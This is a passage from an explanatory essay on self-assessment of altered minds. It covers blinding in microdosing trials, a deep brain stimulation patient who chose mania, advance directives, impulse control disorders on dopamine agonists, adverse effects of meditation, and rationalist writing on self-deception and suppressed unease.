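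Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether the blind held. The guesses of people who thought they had taken a microdose are more informative. These were right about 45% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. People could partly detect the drug, but more than half of the time when they thought they felt it, they had swallowed an empty capsule. Those who reported using larger doses guessed better, and Szigeti and colleagues put the threshold for beating chance at about 12 micrograms of LSD, just below the average reported dose of 13.

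On microdose days, people rated their mood, energy and creativity about five points higher out of 100 than on placebo days. After the researchers accounted for people's guesses about which capsule they had taken, the only difference that remained significant was in how strongly people felt a drug effect. Ratings depended far more on what people believed they had taken. In 21 of 22 comparisons between days with the same kind of capsule, people gave significantly better ratings when they thought it was a microdose. Scores on the cognitive tests did not depend significantly on either the capsule or the belief.

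This analysis could hide a real benefit. If the drug improves mood and people guess "microdose" whenever they feel unusually cheerful, then comparing only days with the same guess mostly compares cheerful days with other cheerful days, which removes most of the drug's effect. This is harder to rule out because participants guessed after completing the ratings. However, most said they had recognised the drug from physical and perceptual sensations, and 86% said they had been wondering what they had taken before anyone asked. The comparison between groups after four weeks, which did not use the guesses, also found no significant benefit.

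*The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'*, a later paper, reanalyses the trial's daily and weekly ratings together with the guesses. As its title suggests, giving some people a placebo does not by itself control for what they expect. *Keeping the promise* (2024), a critique of microdosing research, points out that blinding ought to be easier with microdoses than with full doses, because the effects are supposed to be subtle. But a dose too small to feel may also do nothing, and people who can feel a dose will know they didn't get the placebo. One partial remedy is a placebo with noticeable effects, such as niacin, which earlier researchers used in trials of full psychedelic doses.

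For someone testing a drug alone, the best protection is to include measurements that belief is unlikely to change, such as scores on timed problems, and to write down a guess each time about what was in the capsule. If the guesses are much better than chance, improvements in self-rated mood or creativity may come from knowing what was taken.

### Changes that last

A trial that alternates between a drug and a placebo works only if the effect of each period wears off before the next begins. Suppose each week on a drug permanently raises a test score by one point, and someone takes the drug in weeks 1 and 3 and the placebo in weeks 2 and 4. If the score starts at 50, it will be 51, 51, 52 and 52. The average is 51.5 for both the drug weeks and the placebo weeks, so the drug appears to do nothing even though the score has risen by two points. The trial would miss permanent damage in the same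 way.

An effect that takes months to appear causes a similar problem, because it may show up during a placebo week or after the trial has ended. To study slow or lasting effects, researchers can compare separate groups of people, as Szigeti and colleagues did for the four-week results. An individual who changes permanently has no comparison group and must rely on old test results, other people's observations and their own memory, which the change may have affected.

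The sleep and drug trials in adults also changed very little about what people wanted. A participant would want to recall more words whether on amphetamine or a placebo, and could agree afterwards on which score was better. People whose motives undergo a lasting change, as some patients' do, may disagree with their former selves about which outcome is better. It would also be hard to justify randomly assigning healthy volunteers to such a change.

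The participants were not typical users either. Ilieva and colleagues excluded anyone who had taken stimulants before, so their results may not apply to people who take them regularly because they find them helpful. In the microdosing trial, about three-quarters of participants said they actively advocated psychedelic drug use, and their high hopes may have made the placebo response unusually strong. People with no particular expectations might misjudge themselves less, while those who have spent years and a lot of money on a change and want to believe it worked might misjudge themselves more.

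## Case reports: people whose altered judgement had to judge the alteration

Some medical treatments change what patients want or how they judge, sometimes for years. Doctors have described what happened to these patients and what the patients thought of it. These reports usually lack a control group, but they cover far deeper changes than anyone could impose on healthy volunteers.

### A patient who was competent only without stimulation

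A deep brain stimulator, which surgeons implant in the chest, sends electrical pulses through wires to electrodes deep in the brain. Doctors use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. The current probably quiets the neurons around the electrodes, much as destroying them would, but most of the effect ends when someone switches the device off.

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who had had a stimulator for three years. The stimulation had made him manic, and a mood stabiliser did not help. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and his doctors considered him incompetent to make his own decisions. When they adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his insight and judgement returned, but his movement symptoms grew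 so severe that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that relieved his movement symptoms without making him manic.

Without stimulation, the patient could live in a nursing home with a clear mind. With it, he would live on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move reasonably well and manage everyday tasks. After a thorough ethical review, the doctors let him decide while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent to decide about his treatment in that state. He chose the stimulation and the ward, and the doctors had him legally committed to a psychiatric hospital, in accordance with his wishes.

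Their justification was the ordinary rule that a competent patient decides about his own treatment. It did not require them to agree that mania was the better option. The case was unusual because the patient, while competent, chose a treatment that would leave him incompetent.

The man was in a better position to choose than most people facing a deep change. Pugh (2019) points out in *No going back?* that he had already experienced both states, so he did not have to guess what a transformative experience would be like. He also made the choice while the stimulation was not impairing his judgement, and he could remember being manic.

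Even so, he was not neutral when the stimulator was off. A man who cannot get out of bed may give great weight to being able to walk, and he may remember the pleasures of mania better than the debts. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, observe that such a patient is always either stimulated or unstimulated, so he has no impartial state from which to compare the two. Philosophers have disagreed about his reasons. Walter Glannon discussed the case in terms of autonomy, while Felicitas Kraemer thought that what mattered to the patient was feeling like himself. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, calls such readings somewhat speculative because Kraemer relied on the testimony of a single patient.

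Once the man was manic again, he could not competently reverse his decision, and he probably could not have adjusted the device himself. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a Dutch article on the ethics of stimulation, note that patients can stop taking a tablet but depend largely on a doctor to change a stimulator's settings. But the doctors could have turned the stimulation down from time to time and asked him again. Each check would have put him back in bed for a while, but it would have shown whether he still agreed with the choice when he was competent.

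Reversing the stimulation restored his judgement, but he still had his debts. Switching off a stimulator also does not return the brain exactly to its earlier state. Inserting the electrodes leaves some scarring. Pugh cites a study in which people treated for a movement disorder for more than four and a half years kept some of the benefit after the current stopped. He also mentions two patients who developed epilepsy after stimulation for chronic pain.

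Pugh distinguishes a change that will eventually wear off from one that somebody can end at will. A cold is temporary, but the person who has it cannot decide when it ends. Most effects of a stimulator can be ended at will, which makes them unusually easy to test. But the person who can end them may be a doctor, who may need the patient's consent.

### Binding a later self

The man's choice worked much like an advance directive, a document in which a competent person says how doctors should treat them if they later become unable to decide. Some directives, often called Ulysses contracts, tell doctors to ignore the person's later objections. The name comes from the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Parfit's young Russian wanted the same kind of protection against his middle-aged self.

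A directive of this kind usually has force only if the later self is incompetent. Under the law of England and Wales, which Meier and D'Sa use as their example, an earlier decision cannot bind a competent patient, even if it was made competently. To be competent, a patient must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. This test covers reasoning but not values. Gandhi could pass it easily after taking the murder pill, so a medical directive would not let his doctors give him an antidote against his will.

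Meier and D'Sa illustrate the gap with an imaginary patient, Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and then develops bowel cancer. With the device on, her mood is low and she refuses a demanding operation that might prolong her life. With it off, she feels more confident and prefers the operation. She understands the options and is competent either way. Meier and D'Sa propose that doctors offer such patients the chance to decide once in each state, allowing up to a few hours for the effects of the current to wear off. If the answers differ, doctors could:

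- follow the answer the patient gives in their usual state;
- follow the latest answer;
- follow the earliest answer;
- show the patient the reasons they gave in the other state and ask again;
- change the treatments on offer until the patient gives the same answer in both states.

Meier and D'Sa do not say which method is best in general, because that depends on what one thinks makes a preference a person's own. Recording the reasons seems the most informative. If Ruth refuses the operation because she has overestimated the risk of dying, she can correct the mistake in her other state. If she refuses because recovery seems unbearable, she really does value things differently in the two states. But people often can't tell which of their reasons come from the stimulation, and Ruth must still read her recorded reasons in one state or the other.

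The main objection to binding directives is that the person who signed may no longer exist. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, explains this objection using Parfit's theory of identity. On this theory, a person persists through overlapping chains of memories, intentions, beliefs and desires. A chain is strong enough if, over any day, it has at least half the number of connections that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person. If a change breaks the chain, a directive made beforehand imposes one person's wishes on another. Doctors following the directive might, for example, withhold life-saving treatment from someone who never agreed to this.

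Sabine Müller and colleagues replied that directives benefit patients by letting them exercise their autonomy, and that anyone who accepts a theory like Parfit's can decline to write one. Pugh thinks this reply assumes what it needs to prove, because if the signer no longer exists, the directive may harm the current patient. However, he thinks stimulation is very unlikely to break enough psychological connections to end one person and begin another; severe dementia is a more plausible example.

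A simpler objection is that the later patient, even if they are the same person, may have interests that the earlier self didn't foresee, such as a fear of the ward or an enjoyment of life. Directives are therefore easier to defend when the signer knows what will happen. In *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth (2020) discuss patients who ask for compulsory hospital care because they don't trust their own suicidal impulses. They conclude that such care is not justified when there is significant uncertainty about whether it helps or about the patient's ability to decide. The man with the stimulator had a stronger case, because he and his doctors had already seen what each setting did.

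### How often stimulation changes a personality

Interview studies from the early 2000s suggested that stimulation often left patients estranged from themselves. One patient said, "I do not feel like myself anymore." Many ethicists then wrote about what such changes meant for identity and responsibility.

Frederic Gilbert and colleagues reviewed this literature and found that it relied on limited evidence, and often on speculation, about how common the changes were and whether stimulation caused them. Robyn Bluhm and colleagues added that extreme cases such as mania are a poor guide to ordinary treatment because they raise different problems from the adjustments typical patients face. Neither criticism rules out personality change, and according to Pugh, Gilbert's team still considered the possibility an important ethical concern.

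Apparent personality changes after deep brain stimulation may have causes other than the current. Parkinson's disease itself progresses, and patients may have trouble adjusting even to a successful treatment. When someone whose spouse has cared for them for ten years suddenly needs less help, both may find the marriage difficult. Relatives who know about the electrodes may also interpret ordinary irritability differently. Researchers have lacked good ways to measure the changes, and *Deep Brain Stimulation: In Search of Reliable Instruments for Assessing Complex Personality-Related Changes* is an attempt to find some.

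The case of the 62-year-old man is stronger evidence than most, because his mood changed with the device's settings. If patients don't feel different until months after surgery and nobody turns the current down to check, a doctor can't easily separate the effect of stimulation from everything else that happened in those months.

His case is still weak evidence of how common such reactions are, because doctors are more likely to write up a surprising patient than an ordinary one. More than 200,000 people have received stimulators for movement disorders. If only one in 10,000 had an extraordinary reaction, that would be about 20 cases, enough for philosophers to discuss for years. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert warn of this bias when doctors extend stimulation to new psychiatric illnesses based on case histories and small series. They mention a proposal to record every such patient in a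 central register.

They also point out that a change in self-image is not necessarily bad. Most people revise theirs after a divorce or bereavement, and a patient whose life has revolved around compulsive rituals may feel liberated when these stop. They therefore think the important question is whether patients experience a change as disruptive or freeing. A patient's answer is useful evidence, although the stimulation may also affect the answer if the patient is manic.

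### Gambling on dopamine drugs

The evidence is better for Parkinson's disease drugs, because researchers have surveyed hundreds of patients. The disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, so doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, which imitate it. Dopamine also affects motivation and reward, and some patients on these drugs develop impulse control disorders, in which they compulsively gamble, shop, eat or seek sex.

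Estimates of how many patients are affected vary widely, probably in large part because studies count different things. Martins, Faria and colleagues (2021), in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*, found figures from 2.6% to 34.8% in the studies they reviewed. Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease patients*, identified nine cases among 217 patients in Shanghai (about 4%), after a specialist interviewed everyone who seemed to have a problem. A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, found that about 45% of patients had at least one such behaviour. That figure includes binge eating (23.2%) and absorption in hobbies (14.7%), as well as pathological gambling (4.2%).

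Comparisons within a single study are more informative. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders* reports these disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients in Spain and 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. The risk rose with the dose of dopamine agonist. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) reports the disorders in 15.4% of patients in Luxembourg who took an agonist and 6.9% of those who did not. If the drug caused the whole difference, it accounted for a little over half of the cases among its users.

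Patients and doctors did not choose these drugs at random, so some of the difference may reflect who receives them. The Spanish patients with compulsions were also more likely to have had such problems before, or to have been impulsive by temperament. But the compulsions are much harder to blame on Parkinson's disease, because people without it also develop them when they take dopamine agonists for a prolactinoma, a tumour of the pituitary gland. *Treatment of Prolactinoma* gives rates of 8% to 25%, and describes a survey in which 8% of treated patients and none of the controls showed signs of hypersexuality.

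It is less clear how many patients recognise the problem. According to *Impulse Control Disorders and Dopamine-Related Creativity*, the doctor who first described gambling as a typical problem of this kind found several gamblers among his patients by chance. They may not have mentioned it because they were ashamed, saw no connection with their tablets, or didn't think they had a problem. The high rates in surveys show that many patients will report the behaviour when asked directly. But a survey that relies on patients' own answers misses anyone who doesn't see their behaviour as unusual, so it cannot show how many people lack insight.

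A patient can also recognise the behaviour without recognising its cause. A man who starts gambling at 60 may know how much he has lost but assume he has always had a weakness for gambling. His wife, who remembers that he never gambled before, has better evidence about whether the drug is responsible.

Most patients improve when they take less of the drug. *Progress of non-motor symptoms in early-onset Parkinson's disease* reports that lowering the dose usually helps control the compulsions, and in the European survey most compulsions were less common among people who had stopped taking agonists than among those still taking them. Eugenia Mamikonyan and colleagues (2008) followed up a small group of patients after an average of more than two years. All 12 who had stopped or greatly reduced the drug reported at least some improvement, and ten no longer had a diagnosable disorder. On average,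 these patients were taking more levodopa, another dopamine treatment, and their movement symptoms had not clearly worsened. They could therefore reverse the change without the terrible consequences that the man with the stimulator faced.

Stopping can still be hard. *Parkinson's Disease*, a 2026 review, advises doctors to taper the drug and notes that some patients resist. Others have withdrawal symptoms. *Rasagiline Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease* lists panic attacks, depression, sweating, pain and drug cravings among them, and says that levodopa does not relieve them. Rabinak and Nirenberg (2010) found this syndrome in five of 26 patients who reduced a dopamine agonist, and all five had previously developed compulsions on the drug. If this pattern is general, patients who develop compulsions, and so have the strongest reason to stop, are also the most likely to have withdrawal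 symptoms.

Some patients come to crave the treatment itself. *Nonmotor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease in 2012* describes a condition in which people take dopamine drugs compulsively, even when they have no movement symptoms to relieve. This craving directly hinders recovery, because patients have to cut back on a drug that makes them want more of it. They may need help from a doctor who controls the prescription or a relative who keeps the tablets. Gambling losses remain after the compulsion ends, and a broken marriage or a criminal record may too.

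These rates don't measure how often an arbitrary change to the brain would disturb someone's motives, because doctors prescribe dopamine agonists for their known effects on movement and regulators approved them after trials. The compulsions are side effects that went largely unrecognised for years, partly because doctors who were measuring tremor and stiffness had no reason to ask about gambling.

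### Lasting harm from meditation

People can also deliberately change how their minds work through practice. Meditators train their attention, and many hope to change how they respond to pain, desire or their sense of self. A person can stop practising at any time, but some of the effects persist.

Willoughby Britton and colleagues (2021) interviewed 96 people who had taken one of three versions of an eight-week mindfulness course. Of these, 58% reported at least one unpleasant effect of meditation, 37% reported an effect that interfered with their lives, and between 6% and 14% had bad effects that lasted. These lasting effects were associated with signs of over-arousal, such as anxiety and insomnia, or of feeling detached from oneself or the world. The interviewers asked about specific experiences, which finds more problems than waiting for people to complain. But everyone in the study meditated,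 so it cannot show how many would have had similar trouble without meditating.

Larger surveys have also found unpleasant effects, though most did not focus on lasting ones. Marco Schlosser and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,232 regular meditators, and about a quarter reported particularly unpleasant experiences that they thought meditation might have caused. This figure could be too low, because the survey excluded people who had quit meditating after a bad experience. Simon Goldberg and colleagues avoided this problem by surveying a sample of Americans and including anyone who had ever meditated. Half of those who had meditated reported at least one adverse effect, and about one in ten reported an effect that impaired their functioning.

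Meditators who reported adverse effects were as glad to have meditated as those who reported none. The benefits may have outweighed the harm, or the unpleasant experiences may have been brief or useful. But meditation can change how people judge distress. Some Buddhist traditions describe fear and misery as normal stages on the path, and a student who accepts this may take a worsening state as a sign of progress, and might be right. To find out, it would help to ask someone who does not meditate and knew the student before they started, and to check things such as sleep and work that matter to the student whatever they believe about the path.

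### Deceiving oneself on purpose

In *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), Nate Soares defends changing one's own beliefs and goals in ways that seem irrational. The essay recommends three techniques: being deliberately inconsistent, keeping some beliefs apart from the rest of one's mind, and changing one's terminal goals (the things one wants for their own sake). A runner who knows she will probably lose might run faster if part of her is certain she will win. Someone who studies mathematics only to get a job might study harder if they came to love it for itself.

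When readers objected, Soares maintained that some useful states of mind can be reached only through self-deception. He also said he could construct a game in which the best move is to change one's terminal goals, however one defines the term. He is right that such games exist, as in Carl Shulman's example of deterrence, where an agent gained by coming to value revenge. But one reader who used similar methods thought Soares had misdescribed them. A student can throw himself into mathematics because it serves a further goal without changing that goal, and can drop mathematics if it stops being useful.

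The reader's version is easier to undo because a student who keeps her original goal can use it to check whether the new enthusiasm still helps. If she has really replaced the goal, she may keep studying long after the job has gone. Protecting a false belief carries a similar risk. The runner has to ignore evidence about her chances to keep believing that she will win, and this may also lead her to ignore evidence that she is injuring herself.

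Soares later disclaimed the essay in a note at the top. He wrote that his younger self had lacked the skill to keep the good in such methods and discard the bad, and that people can have all the benefits without damaging their ability to form true beliefs. He was judging a change he had made to himself, so his rejection shows that at least one person could use these techniques and later turn against them. It doesn't show that the techniques harmed him or that they worked, because he reported no measurements. People whose self-deception succeeded completely would be unlikely to write such a note.

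### Switching off an alarm

Anna Salamon, a founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, was concerned with techniques that make people worse at noticing what is happening to them. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), she distinguishes two kinds of learning by trial and error. A child who whittles wood learns how wood and knives behave, and so sees more of the world. A tutor who tries to make students look as if they understand may gradually learn which cues make them nod. Both tutor and students then find it harder to notice that the students don't understand, although nobody meant to deceive anyone.

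Her organisation taught people to reason carefully and to act on their conclusions, including strange ones about the future of AI. Many people respond to a strange argument by feeling uneasy, changing the subject or carrying on as before, even when they can't find the error. This reaction may protect them from clever mistakes, or from giving up friends, rest and ordinary plans because of an argument they have only just heard. To a teacher, it looks like a failure of reasoning. A student who learns to suppress it will follow arguments further, but may lose that protection.

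Salamon considered this problem in the discussion of her essay. Suppose one part of a person reasons explicitly, while another feels alarm and shuts the reasoning off when it seems to be going wrong. A technique that weakens the alarm reveals more to the reasoning part, but it also hides whatever the alarm had detected. She admitted she was not entirely satisfied with her distinction.

If the student judges the result by explicit reasoning alone, the technique will seem to have worked, because the objections have stopped. A friend might notice that the student no longer sleeps or sees anyone. Dropping the technique may let the unease return, but a habit that took months to weaken could take months to recover, and in the meantime the student may have left a job or a partner. Salamon based her evidence on watching people at her own organisation and gave no count of how many students were harmed.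 Her essay is most useful as a suggestion to record, before trying such a technique, which arguments or plans make one uneasy and what one would expect to see if the unease were justified.
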